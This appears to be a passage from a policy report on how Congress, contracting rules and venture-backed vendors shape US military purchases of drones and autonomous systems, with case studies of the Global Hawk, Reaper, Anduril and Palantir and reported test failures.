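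A congressional source told the Center that the Global Hawk was a "technology push rather than a requirements pull", meaning that the company developed the capability before commanders had said exactly what they needed. The Air Force then sent the aircraft to war zones while it was still in development. The price of one Global Hawk rose from about $88 million in 2001 to $223 million in 2012. In May 2011 the Pentagon's chief tester, Michael Gilmore, reported that important parts of the Block 30 version failed at high rates. In near-continuous operations it spent less than half the required time over its targets, and Gilmore judged it "not operationally effective" for that work.

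The alternative to the Block 30 was the U-2, a crewed spy plane from the 1950s that the Air Force had upgraded repeatedly. The Block 30 could fly for 28 to 35 hours, compared with 10 to 12 for the U-2. But the U-2 flew higher, had defences against missiles and coped better with bad weather, and it already met the military's requirements. In late 2011 the Air Force decided to stop buying Block 30s, put the existing ones into storage and keep the U-2. It expected to save $2.5 billion over five years.

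The two sides argued over what the U-2 and the Global Hawk cost to fly. Air Force figures put both at roughly $32,000 an hour. James Moran, a Virginia Democrat on the House defence appropriations subcommittee, said these figures were flawed and that the drone was cheaper. Northrop Grumman had been circulating an analysis with the same conclusion. General Mark Welsh of the Air Force replied that the hourly cost was the wrong comparison. U-2s flew from bases near their targets, while Global Hawks usually flew from more central bases, so the Air Force had to pay for more hours in transit. Welsh's argument was sound, but it depended on where the Air Force chose to base the drones.

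The Air Force also had a credibility problem. Early in 2011 it had asked to retire all 33 U-2s and replace them with Block 30s, and Congress had refused. A retired Air Force pilot who worked with the service's congressional liaison office told the Center that the idea came from a search for money to buy F-22 fighters and had "zero analysis" behind it. That same year, the Pentagon's procurement chief had told Congress that the Global Hawk programme was essential to national security, so members had some reason to doubt the opposite claim when they heard it a few months later.

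Armed Forces Journal's *Unloved Aerial Vehicles* interpreted the decision as part of a retreat from drones. The Air Force had also cancelled a planned successor to the Reaper and cut its yearly Reaper purchases from 48 to 24, without similar cuts to crewed aircraft. That pattern fits a service protecting its pilots' jobs. But the Air Force had preferred the U-2 to a drone before, and had better reasons than protecting pilots. According to Ehrhard, Compass Cope, a high-altitude drone of the 1970s, lost its Air Force sponsor in 1976 after cost overruns and two crashes. An enlarged U-2 could do more, and it avoided the problem of getting European permission to fly a drone near airliners. Gilmore's test report gave the Air Force similar grounds for preferring the U-2 in 2011.

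Northrop Grumman campaigned to save the Block 30 Global Hawk. It set up a "Support Global Hawk" website with a form for writing to Congress, and handed out fliers showing 303 suppliers in 36 states. Twenty-six lobbyists, several of them former senior staff of the appropriations committees, reported working on Global Hawk or surveillance issues. The company's employees and political action committee gave members of the House Armed Services Committee about $584,000 in the 2012 election cycle, 46% more than in the previous one.

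The committee's chairman, Howard "Buck" McKeon, represented Palmdale. He also co-chaired the Congressional Unmanned Systems Caucus, a group of House members who promoted drones. A caucus can't spend public money, so his chairmanship of the committee mattered far more. He received at least $113,000 from Northrop Grumman's employees and political action committee after becoming the House committee's senior Republican in 2009, compared with $28,950 in the four years before. The donations clearly rose with his position, but it's unclear whether they changed his views, because the factory in his district already gave him a reason to support the company.

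Congress ordered the Air Force to keep flying the Block 30s through 2014, at about $260 million a year, and to spend up to $443 million on three more. The Senate Armed Services Committee had accepted the Air Force's case but gave way to the House in negotiations. When the Air Force still had not bought the three aircraft, McKeon and Moran wrote to Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel in May 2013 to insist on the purchase. The Air Force complied, though its spokesman called them "excess to need".

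Roscoe Bartlett, the Maryland Republican whose subcommittee drafted the order, later said his colleagues saw "the military as a jobs program". But he also said the Air Force had never convinced him that scrapping new drones would save money.

The Pentagon reversed itself in February 2014, when Hagel announced that it would keep the Global Hawk and retire the U-2. He called it a close decision and explained that the drone's operating costs had come down. Congress blocked the U-2's retirement, so the Air Force kept flying both.

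The Air Force's reversal weakens any claim that the Global Hawk Block 30 was worthless, and supporters could say that Congress saved a useful aircraft from a hasty decision. It also shows how quickly a service's stated needs can change. But it doesn't justify buying the three extra aircraft, because the Air Force could have kept the drones it already had and waited for costs to fall. Political pressure is the best explanation for that purchase, since on the evidence available in 2012 the Block 30 had failed its tests, had no clear cost advantage over the U-2, and was no longer wanted by the Air Force.

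### The Reaper after 2020

The Reaper carries more weapons than the Predator and became the Air Force's main armed drone in the Middle East. Reaper purchases were already falling by fiscal 2020. Congress funded the 12 aircraft the Air Force requested that year, the smallest request in at least five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The Air Force requested no MQ-9 Reapers for fiscal 2021. It cancelled plans for 31 over four years and requested about $172 million to start closing General Atomics' production line in Poway, California. Congress instead bought 16 for $286 million, as Military Times reported in *Congress resurrected the MQ-9 Reaper program* (2020). That was more than the nine the Air Force had earlier expected to buy that year.

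The Air Force again asked for none in fiscal 2022. House appropriators proposed adding six, Defense Daily reported. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee also proposed six, at a cost of $115 million, according to Inside Defense.

| Fiscal year | Earlier Air Force plan | Air Force request | Congressional action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 12 | Funded 12 |
| 2021 | 9 | 0 | Added 16 |
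| 2022 | 17 | 0 | House drafts added 6 |

The Air Force gave military reasons for ending Reaper purchases. It had more of the aircraft than it expected to need, and it was preparing for possible war with countries such as China, whose air defences would threaten a slow aircraft far more than anything in Afghanistan had. Breaking Defense reported that House appropriators quoted the argument about surplus aircraft but rejected it because they thought the Air Force had not planned properly for a successor.

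That objection could be about commanders running short of surveillance if production ends before a replacement exists, or about a factory running short of work. Kurth's follow-on imperative predicts that the government will place another order when a factory needs work. The 16 aircraft would solve both problems, so we can't tell from the order alone which mattered more to the committee.

It is also unclear who counts as the Reaper's user. C4ISRNET's *Get ready for another fight over the future of the MQ-9 Reaper* describes a large group that wanted to keep the aircraft, including General Atomics and members of Congress with Reaper units in their districts, but also Air National Guard squadrons and the regional commanders who relied on Reapers for surveillance. Those commanders received the video without paying for the aircraft from their own budgets, so they had little reason to ask for fewer.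 The Air Force paid for the aircraft, so it had a reason to understate how useful they were.

Supporters could point to other missions. In *Reimagining the MQ-9 Reaper* (2021), the think tank that published Ehrhard's history argued that Reapers could help watch the Arctic and that their crews would be essential in the move towards more autonomous aircraft. The Marine Corps also asked for six Reapers in fiscal 2022. The Marines could have spent the money on other things, so their request is better evidence of continuing need than any argument from the manufacturer, though it doesn't show that the Air Force needed more.

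The effect of the political push is fairly easy to judge for the 16 Reapers in fiscal 2021. The Air Force had also asked for money to shut the factory, so it probably wasn't leaving the Reaper out of its request in the hope that Congress would pay for it. Without Congress, it would probably have bought none that year.

### Early support and late rescue

Congress supported the Predator before the Air Force wanted it, and bought Global Hawks and Reapers after the Air Force had stopped wanting them. The early support cost much less. Lewis claimed a little over $100 million in Predator earmarks, while Congress set aside up to $443 million for three unwanted Global Hawks. Early support also leaves the military free to reject the aircraft later, whereas buying aircraft it no longer wants overrides a decision it has already made.

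The Predator's success does not prove that Congress is good at choosing drones. The Predator and the Block 30 both did badly in tests, and nobody in 1994 could have known that a war in Afghanistan would suit the Predator so well. Ehrhard describes a central Pentagon office that took over several drone programmes in 1993. Only the Predator reached operational service before the office closed in 1998. People remember the Predator because it worked, and rarely mention the other programmes when they defend earmarks.

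*Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* (Grant, 2020) compares ten cases of drone development in the Air Force and Navy, including the Predator, the Global Hawk and the Reaper. Grant found that the services tended to adopt a drone when it solved a military problem and had steady funding, and that civilian leaders no longer had inordinate influence over the outcome. This supports an explanation based on need, but it doesn't rule out politics, because steady funding comes from Congress. For example, the Predator had a military problem to solve in 1994, and Congress supplied the money.

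These cases are evidence about buying incentives, not autonomy. Crews on the ground flew the Predator and the Reaper and decided when to fire, and the Global Hawk carried cameras and other sensors but no weapons. The pressures that kept these drones in production also depended heavily on factories, suppliers and military units spread across congressional districts. Software that lets an existing drone choose its own targets needs no new assembly line, so the jobs argument that helped the Global Hawk may be much weaker for autonomy sold as software.

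## How do contract and budget rules favour new autonomous systems?

Software gets little of the protection that factory jobs gave the Global Hawk, but contract law favours it in other ways. Since the late 1980s Congress has created several faster alternatives to the ordinary purchasing rules. They suit products that a firm can adapt from civilian technology and demonstrate within months. Drone software and small drones fit that description far better than fighters or warships do, although Congress did not write the rules specifically for autonomy.

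### From prototype to production without a second competition

The other transaction agreement (OTA) began in 1989 as a temporary power for DARPA to fund research. Congress later made it permanent, gave it to the whole Pentagon and extended it to prototypes and production. Suppose the Army used one for the brigade that keeps losing drones to jamming. Going by GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report from the Government Accountability Office, the purchase would run roughly as follows:

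1. An Army office describes what it wants. It can approach firms directly or go through a consortium, a standing pool of companies and universities that work on one type of technology.
2. Firms send proposals. The office can hear them in person instead of reading long written bids.
3. An agreements officer, who has special training and the legal power to sign, negotiates terms with the chosen firm or firms. They start from a "blank sheet of paper" and can draft the work plan together.
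4. The firms build prototypes, and the Army tries them out.
5. If a prototype succeeds, the Army can order production from its maker without inviting rivals, provided that firms competed for the prototype agreement and the agreement allowed for this. The order can take the form of another OTA or a standard contract.

Step 5 makes winning the prototype agreement very valuable. Firms compete when officials know least about their products, and a company that builds a better drone a year later may get no chance to bid. The Army can reduce this problem by paying several firms to build prototypes, as the Space Force did in 2023 when it hired four teams to develop command software for missile-warning satellites. Under the U.S. Code (2023), a follow-on production award above $100 million also requires notice to Congress and a senior official's written finding that the OTA route is essential to critical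 national security objectives.

OTAs are exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the rulebook for ordinary contracts), the laws that require competition, and the standards for how contractors calculate their costs. An agreements officer can add some of these protections to an OTA, but has to think of them and get the contractor to agree. Under a standard contract, for example, the government can end the deal on its own and the contractor generally can't. Officials told GAO that some OTAs let either side end the agreement.

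In principle the authority exists to attract firms that don't normally sell to the military. The Pentagon can use a prototype OTA if any one of four conditions holds:

- at least one "nontraditional" contractor or nonprofit research institution takes a significant part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- the firms pay a set share of the cost;
- a senior official approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

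Broadly, a firm counts as nontraditional if it hasn't recently held a Pentagon contract under the full cost accounting standards. Size doesn't matter, so Microsoft, Google and Palantir have all qualified. A prime contractor can also qualify for the agreement by bringing in a nontraditional firm as a subcontractor.

### Who received the money

Spending through OTAs rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO. Toh and Ayoub write that most of the money has gone to prime contractors, but they rely on a 2019 POGO report and a 2024 newsletter, and GAO's newer figures don't establish whether this is true.

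Between fiscal 2021 and 2024 the Pentagon committed $62.9 billion through OTAs. The four traditional contractors among the ten largest recipients, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon, together received $8.2 billion directly, or 13%. Another $24.5 billion went to four organisations that manage consortia and pass most of the money on to members, but the Pentagon's contract database often doesn't record which members got it. Some of that money surely reached traditional contractors, but these records don't show whether their total came to more than half of all OTA commitments.

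GAO examined 18 large Army and Space Force weapons projects that used prototype OTAs and found that traditional firms such as Raytheon and Lockheed Martin led most of them, with newer firms as subcontractors. In four consortia that GAO looked at, however, nontraditional firms led 50 to 60% of projects. The 18 projects came from the Pentagon's costliest weapons, so traditional firms probably lead less often on smaller work such as drone software.

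In the same sample of large weapons projects, only two of the 18 planned to use the shortcut from prototype to production. Ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts after further development, two would field only prototypes, and the other four hadn't decided. Officials preferred standard contracts for complex weapons because they wanted better cost data and legal protection. Some Army officials had wanted to use OTAs for production, but their leaders told them the projects were too expensive.

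Production OTAs have mostly gone to software, computer systems and weapons adapted from commercial products. A module that keeps a drone on target after the link fails could fit this description, so the brigade's purchase might go straight from a successful prototype to an order for thousands. A new missile usually couldn't go straight to a large order, because its maker may still need to build a factory and arrange spare parts.

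### Commercial products and missing price data

Another route is the commercial solutions opening. An office announces a broad need, firms propose products to meet it, and officials choose among the proposals on merit. The Pentagon treats everything it buys this way as commercial. In March 2025 Secretary Hegseth told the department to use these openings or OTAs by default when buying software.

The word "commercial" matters because of the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962. Congress passed it after learning that contractors, mostly in defence, were overcharging the government. When competition is too weak to set a fair price, the act requires a contractor to hand over its cost and pricing data and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If they aren't, the government can claim money back.

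Congress has since greatly narrowed the act. Toh and Ayoub report that the threshold for certified data rose from $100,000 per contract in 1962 to $10 million in 2025. Inflation alone would have raised it to just over $1 million. Congress has also exempted nontraditional contractors. An order for 900 drones at $10,000 each would now fall below the threshold, and a firm can split a bigger order to stay under it. TransDigm, which makes aircraft spare parts, avoided providing certified data on 95% of its contracts between 2017 and 2019 and earned $20.8 million in excess profits.

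Commercial products are exempt at any price, on the theory that selling to other customers keeps the price fair. In the 1990s Congress widened the exemption to cover products "of a type" that the public uses, even if the seller developed them mainly for the military. Honeywell doubled the price of an engine for the Chinook helicopter after officials classed the engine as commercial.

The Pentagon has applied the exemption to licences for Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven resembles supply-chain software that Palantir sells to companies, but no company needs a version that handles classified data and helps choose targets. The Navy's purchases of Anduril's underwater drones also count as commercial. Anduril says it builds them from off-the-shelf components, but that doesn't give the Navy a market price for the finished vehicle, particularly if it needs to carry weapons.

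Toh and Ayoub don't show that the Pentagon overpaid for either product. Cost data would also be less useful for judging Maven's price than an engine's, because another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make and most of the price pays for past development. But officials without cost data or comparable sales must judge the price largely by what the seller asks and what the software seems worth to them.

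A new entrant can qualify for several exemptions from the act at once. A company like Anduril might sell a drone through an OTA, as a commercial product, as a nontraditional contractor or in an order below $10 million, and any one of these would be enough. A prime contractor that develops a jam-resistant radio solely for the Army qualifies for fewer. The rules therefore make autonomy somewhat easier to buy than this kind of radio, which is one alternative to it. They don't favour autonomy over every alternative, since a start-up selling drones with fibre-optic cables could use the same exemptions.

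### Ceilings of $10 billion and $20 billion

In March 2026 the Army gave Anduril an enterprise agreement, a single contract covering most of what a company sells to the government. The agreement replaced more than 120 separate procurement actions and is worth up to $20 billion over ten years, which the U.S. Army (2026) called "the maximum potential value, not an obligated amount". The Palantir agreement, which has a $10 billion ceiling, merged that company's contracts in a similar way in 2025.

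Both ceilings are large compared with the companies' defence revenue. If the Army spent the full amounts evenly, Anduril would receive $2 billion a year, more than twice its fiscal 2025 total, and Palantir would receive $1 billion a year, slightly more than its total. But the government did not commit to spending anything close to these sums when it signed the agreements. The Anduril contract notice, quoted in DefenseScoop (2026), leaves funding to be "determined with each order".

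Actual spending can end up far below an agreement's ceiling. Microsoft's 2021 agreement to make augmented-reality headsets for soldiers had a ceiling of $21.9 billion. The headsets had hardware and software problems, and the Army cut the programme back. GAO found that the Army had committed about $1.4 billion by April 2025, or 6% of the original ceiling.

A large ceiling still helps the company by making the next purchase easier. Before the agreement, an office that wanted Anduril's Lattice software, which connects sensors and drones and helps operators control them, might have needed a new contract, with negotiations and legal review. Now it can place an order at prices already agreed. Within days of the agreement, DroneXL (2026) reported that the Army had placed the first order. The Army also gets a bigger discount as its yearly spending rises, which gives it a reason to keep buying from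 Anduril. A rival would have to beat the discounted price and offer a product good enough to justify months of extra paperwork.

The Army says the agreement won't replace competition on any future programme. That promise may have little effect on small additions to its existing systems, which officials can order without starting a programme. Congress still has to provide the money for any spending up to the agreement's ceiling, either through yearly appropriations or through reconciliation, a separate budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But when money arrives late in the year, or in an unexpected lump, officials can spend it fastest through an existing contract.

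Mathews (2026), writing in *Fortune*, sees the Anduril deal as part of a shift from small pilot projects to big bets on a few start-ups. Such a shift would help the chosen start-ups far more than the others. A start-up without an enterprise agreement now faces the same disadvantage against Anduril that Anduril once faced against Lockheed Martin.

### The overhaul of November 2025

On 7 November 2025 Hegseth announced that the Defense Acquisition System would become the Warfighting Acquisition System. His memorandum put weapons buying on a "wartime footing", according to the law firm Covington (2025). Lehrer, Sopcisak and colleagues (2025), in *War Secretary Announces Strategy Regarding Defense Acquisition Reform*, identify "speed to capability" as the memorandum's guiding principle. Under the accompanying strategy, the department accepts more risk in exchange for speed and uses commercial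 technology more widely.

It also blames the Truth in Negotiations Act for slowing contracts down. The Pentagon promised to apply the act less and to let the "competitive pressures of the market" control cost and quality. But the act applies only where there isn't enough competition to set a price, so competition can't control cost and quality on those contracts. The problem gets worse if the Pentagon also places more production orders without inviting rivals to bid.

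Mondaq reported that a second memorandum began to dismantle the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. Under this system, the services had to justify what they wanted to buy in documents reviewed by officers from across the armed forces. The process was slow, but it left a dated record of what the services said they needed. The new process gives more responsibility to officials who oversee portfolios of related programmes, and the Pentagon says that soldiers' needs will drive it. Whether outsiders can check that claim will depend on what those officials write down.

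Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that sceptics worried the Pentagon would buy products that never matured, or pay for several programmes where one would do. Duplication is less of a concern for cheap drones than for aircraft, because paying three firms for prototypes may cost less than committing to the wrong one. The worry about immature products is harder to dismiss, since the administration had already halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office.

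### What speed buys, and what it costs

The best argument for the newer rules is that the fixed specifications in ordinary contracts suit constantly changing AI software badly. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at commercial AI firms, who found the Pentagon an attractive customer but its contracts a serious obstacle. They preferred agreements that came quickly and left room to negotiate and revise the work. This is good evidence of what would attract the firms, though suppliers are unlikely to ask for stricter terms.

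OTAs can save time, but the savings vary. One official told GAO that firms typically took one to two months to submit proposals for an OTA, compared with three to six for a standard contract. Across the projects in GAO's sample, however, the whole award process took from one to 16 months. In its own guide, the Pentagon calls it a myth that OTAs are always faster, because the two sides may have to negotiate every term.

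A quick contract doesn't make immature technology work. In 2019 the Army used an other transaction agreement (OTA) to develop a longer-range howitzer, then cancelled it after finding that the upgraded gun couldn't withstand repeated firing. GAO attributes the failure to the technology rather than the contract. The case is mainly a reason to doubt that slow contracting is the chief cause of soldiers' lack of new weapons.

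The most direct evidence on price comes from one official who had run a production OTA. The official thought the government would have got a better deal under a standard contract, which would have required the company to reveal more about its costs. There are no systematic data to test this. The Pentagon can't tell how often prototype OTAs lead to standard production contracts. It reported 48 such contracts for fiscal 2023, but GAO found that only seven had been correctly identified.

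Lock-in may end up costing the military more than a high initial price. OTAs help new firms enter the market, but they also often let firms keep more of the rights to technology that the government paid them to develop. This can leave the military dependent on those firms for repairs and changes, and make it harder for competitors to replace them. The Army advertises that Anduril's products already exchange data with hundreds of military systems. These connections help soldiers see incoming drones in a single picture, but replacing Lattice, Anduril's software, would mean rebuilding many of them and retraining its users.

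Close collaboration with suppliers also makes it easier to choose a solution before anyone has defined the problem. If the brigade's officers work with a maker of autonomy software from the first week, they will probably come to describe their problem as a lack of autonomy. Goussac and Boulanin also see an opportunity for officials to use these conversations to question whether they need an AI capability at all. To do that, officials must know enough to argue with the supplier, and the Pentagon is short of experienced people. One part of it has turned down requests for production OTAs because it lacked experienced agreements officers.

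### Letting firms propose the idea

Starting with a solution can make sense, and *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024), a study of Air Force research grants, gives the best evidence for doing it deliberately. The study compared two kinds of competition for small firms. In a Conventional competition, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In an Open competition, which it introduced in 2018, firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

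Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget determined how many could win. Firms just above the cut-off should therefore closely resemble firms just below it, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because better firms win more grants. The main analysis covered 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such a grant before, and followed them until January 2023.

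| Later outcome | Effect of winning an Open award | Effect of winning a Conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the grant programme | +11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | No significant effect |
| Patent | +8.9 points | Slightly negative, weak evidence |
| More grants from the same programme | No effect | Positive, weak evidence |

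The Open results are impressive because the first awards were only about $50,000, a third the size of the Conventional ones. But the estimates are imprecise, and Howell and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of the effect on defence contracts. The weak evidence on repeat grants is consistent with a common complaint about "SBIR mills", firms that rely on grants from the Small Business Innovation Research programme and never sell a product.

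Letting firms choose the idea seems to matter in itself, although Open competitions may also have drawn better applicants. They attracted younger firms, more of them from places like Silicon Valley, but the results held after Howell and colleagues controlled for firms' age, size and type of technology. Among Conventional competitions, the less specific ones increased patenting more. And among 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional competition before trying an Open one, winning the Open award still raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points.

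Anduril won an Open award in 2019 and then received at least $756 million in military contracts through 2023. This is weak evidence that the award led to the contracts, since a company with Anduril's investors might well have won them without it.

The study weakens the case for requiring every purchase to start with a request from soldiers. But it covers many technologies besides autonomy, and it measures success by later contracts, investment and patents. None of these measures tests whether a product works in combat, such as whether a drone can find its target through jamming, and the later contract didn't have to be for the same technology. Open winners also used their first award to look for an Air Force partner who might buy their product, so some of the effect may come from meeting a customer rather than from having a better idea.

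## How do vendors sell autonomy, and does it perform as claimed?

When firms propose what the military should buy, officials have to judge the firms' sales pitches. Sellers of autonomy repeatedly make four arguments: the United States is falling behind China, people can't keep up with the data, cheap drones can do the work of expensive platforms, and the products have been proven in Ukraine.

### The sales arguments

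Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of the drone company Shield AI, wrote in 2021 that "China is Netflix, the US military is Blockbuster", referring to the video rental chain that streaming ruined. *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (Schwarz, 2025), an academic article on venture capital and military norms, quotes Tseng and describes an Anduril team with the slogan "China 27". The team disregards any weapon that won't be ready for a war with China by 2027.

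Schwarz thinks the sellers exaggerate the danger from China, and notes that China spends much less on its military than the United States does. Lower spending doesn't prove this, since China could concentrate its forces near Taiwan while the United States keeps forces around the world. But even a grave threat from China wouldn't by itself show which weapon the Pentagon should buy. The Air Force, for example, gave a possible war with China as a reason to stop buying the Reaper.

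Palantir sells AI as a way to cope with too much information. Phil Morris, its head of defence AI in Britain, told a House of Commons defence sub-committee in February 2024 that AI could give every decision-maker "an army of 1,000 interns". According to Parliament's transcript, he added that a person would want to check the interns' work before making a critical decision. This caveat is sensible but weakens the offer, because an officer with no time to read the raw reports may have no time to check the AI's work either. Toh and Ayoub note that military leaders credit Maven with greatly reducing the time it takes to find and strike targets, but faster strikes aren't necessarily more accurate.

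At the same hearing Richard Drake, who runs Anduril's British business, said that AI could give Britain's shrunken forces "more mass" for less money. Anduril made a similar case in testimony to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, calling for "hyper-scale production" and criticising forces that depend on a few "exquisite systems" too expensive to lose. Whether buying many cheap drones saves money depends on how many reach their targets. If a drone costs a tenth as much as a missile but jamming stops nineteen out of twenty, each drone that gets through costs as much as two missiles.

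A combat record is the most persuasive evidence a seller can offer. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, said in March 2025 that the company's Altius drones had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". Five months later he travelled to Taiwan to deliver its first batch of the drones, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*.

### Two weeks or two years

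Anduril and Palantir also told the British sub-committee that software firms work much faster than the ministry is used to. Drake said that companies like Anduril release an update every two weeks, while larger companies tend to charge the government for each update. To attract companies and investors, Morris of Palantir proposed that any technology that succeeds in an experiment should have a chance of reaching the front line within six months.

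Neil Morphett of Lockheed Martin, who testified the same morning, gave a much longer estimate. He said building the AI might take two weeks, but testing, certification and safety work would bring the total to about two years in an existing programme, or five if the ministry first had to approve a new one. Lockheed has less to gain than a start-up from changing the system, but the estimates don't really conflict, because Drake was describing how often Anduril changes its software and Morphett was describing how long a customer takes to accept a product. At those rates, Anduril would produce about fifty updates before the first version entered service.

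Even the fortnightly schedule for updates may be optimistic. Schwarz cites a 2024 *Economist* report that Anduril's updates were "slow to arrive". The Defence Committee (2025) nonetheless concluded that AI was already giving forces an advantage in Ukraine and urged the ministry to embrace it.

### Why investors need large orders soon

A venture capital fund collects money from investors such as pension funds, buys stakes in young companies and tries to sell them at a large profit within about ten years. Most of the stakes do badly, so a few have to make up for the rest, sometimes by growing fifty- or a hundredfold. Schwarz cites an estimate that 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns. Start-ups typically raise more money every 12 to 18 months, and each time they need to persuade investors that the company is worth more than before, even if it isn't profitable yet.

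Defence is an awkward market for funds that invest in start-ups. Budgets grow slowly, contracts can take years, and prime contractors usually pay far less to acquire a start-up than buyers of commercial software firms do. Investors therefore want a defence start-up to grow big enough to sell shares to the public, which requires large orders early. Schwarz quotes two founders of the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, who wrote that the department's usual 18 to 24 months to finalise a contract was a "nonstarter" for chief executives who needed revenue before their next fundraising.

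Anduril's $60 billion valuation is about 66 times what it earned from American defence contracts in fiscal 2025. *Inside Anduril* (Garfinkle, 2026) puts its total 2025 revenue, including foreign and civilian sales, at $2.2 billion and reports that the company projected $4.3 billion for 2026. The valuation had doubled in about a year, according to *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round* (Washington Technology, 2026). By July the company was discussing another round at about $100 billion (Jeans and Wang, 2026, *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*). That valuation would be in the same range as Lockheed Martin's, although Lockheed's defence revenue is more than thirty times Anduril's total revenue.

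A company with such a valuation has a strong reason to hurry its customers, and it benefits from contracts that look large. The Army signed its agreement with Anduril, which has a ceiling of $20 billion, two months before the May 2026 funding round closed. There is no public evidence of how much the agreement affected the valuation, but a high ceiling helps a company that sells its shares on expected growth, even if the Army never spends most of the money.

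### Does venture capital change what the military wants?

Schwarz argues that start-ups and their investors persuade officials that the military lacks something, then offer a product to fill the gap. If she is right, even a dated request from a brigade is weaker evidence of operational need than it seems.

She finds the investors' priorities in the Pentagon's language. A 2022 Pentagon guide to prototyping recommends a "fail fast, fail cheap" approach. In 2023, the Pentagon announced the Replicator programme, which aimed to acquire thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. At an event run by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", as long as nobody broke the law or violated the Constitution.

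Schwarz fears that these habits will lead armed forces to accept flawed products that kill civilians, and will draw money away from projects that have more oversight or are more useful to the military. She is most alarmed that investors who need the defence market to grow quickly stand to gain from war, or at least from the expectation of one.

Schwarz's evidence is mostly speeches, company statements and press reports, which establish the investors' motives better than their effect. The war in Ukraine also gave the Pentagon good reasons to want cheap drones quickly, so Hicks might have set the same deadline if venture capitalists had stayed out of defence. Schwarz accepts that some autonomy may bring an advantage in combat and that the military might benefit from more agility. A stronger test of her argument would compare similar weapons from venture-backed and traditional suppliers, and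 count how often the military fielded each with known faults.

The industry's best reply is that it risks its own money. Anduril designs and builds its products before selling them, whereas governments have traditionally paid contractors to develop weapons. Garfinkle reports that Anduril is far from profitable and that its new factories could take decades to pay off. If the military doesn't want a drone developed this way, Anduril's investors lose their money and taxpayers lose little.

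This is an advantage over contracts that leave the government paying for every overrun. But carrying the financial risk also gives a company a stronger reason to oversell, because once it has built the factory, it needs the order more. Public money also pays for some of the testing. In November 2025, on the same day that an Altius demonstration ended in a crash, the Pentagon announced another purchase of the drones, worth up to $50 million, under a contract for "testing, training and supportability". Investors also don't carry the physical risk if a drone fails in combat.

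### American drones in Ukraine

Early in the war, Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 Ghosts, reconnaissance drones that resemble small helicopters. Reuters interviewed more than a dozen people, including former employees and people working with drones on the battlefield, and found that the first model struggled against Russian jamming. One person with direct knowledge said that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could ruin flight plans. The company replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time, and that it had applied the lessons to an improved model, the Ghost X, which reached the front in December 2023.

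Anduril also sent about 100 Altius drones in 2023. Garfinkle reports that Ukrainian forces stopped using most of them after crashes, missed targets and more trouble with jamming, although Anduril says that Ukraine still uses the Altius. Brian Schimpf, the company's chief executive, admitted to Garfinkle that the drone hadn't matched Ukraine's needs. Anduril had designed it for launch from aircraft, which suits American forces fighting far from their bases. Anduril itself argues for cheap weapons in large numbers, and for most of this war Ukraine was better off with cheap drones that it could launch from the ground and mass-produce.

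The drone may have performed better at sea. In March 2025 Britain announced a £30 million contract to supply more of them for use in the Black Sea, with money from an international fund. The defence ministry later told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with them. The ministry was defending its own purchase, but a further order after three years of war is some evidence that the drone was useful.

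Other American start-ups had similar trouble. Toh and Ayoub describe the companies' drones as error-prone, hard to repair and easy to defeat with fairly basic jamming. A Ukrainian deputy prime minister said that 96% of the million drones sent to the front in 2024 were Ukrainian-made. That share also depends on price and supply, so it isn't a measure of the quality of American products. But it weakens the case for buying them based on the war in Ukraine, because the war's success stories are mostly about Ukrainian drones.

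### Failures in exercises and tests

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The drifting boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and personnel were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning. Sherwood News reported that more than a dozen boats shut down.

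The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, and a boat that stops after a fault is safer than one that carries on. But in a routine follow-up report, Navy personnel complained that company representatives had misguided the military, and four sailors added warnings unusual for such a document. If the complaint is right, that is more worrying than the software fault, because commanders can plan around a weakness only if the supplier tells them about it.

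Anduril's rivals have also had accidents. Two months later, in another naval test off California, a drone boat stalled because of a software problem. A second boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and fell back into the water. The boats came from two competing companies, Saronic and BlackSea, as Reuters reported in August 2025.

Other reported failures of Anduril products involve mechanical parts as often as software:

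| Date | Product | What happened | Reported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Ghost X | Spun out of control and crashed near soldiers in Germany | Rotor problem, which Anduril says it fixed |
| August 2025 | Fury, an uncrewed fighter | Engine damaged before a planned test flight | Mechanical problem |
| August 2025 | Interceptor drone | Crashed and started a 22-acre fire | – |
| November 2025 | Altius | One nosedived 8,000 feet and another spiralled to the ground | Anduril called the reported failures "isolated examples" |
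| Mid-2026 | Rocket motor | Exploded at a test site in Mississippi | Anduril called it routine |

The 2026 explosion comes from Popa (2026), in *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site*, who also cites insiders describing a slipping schedule.

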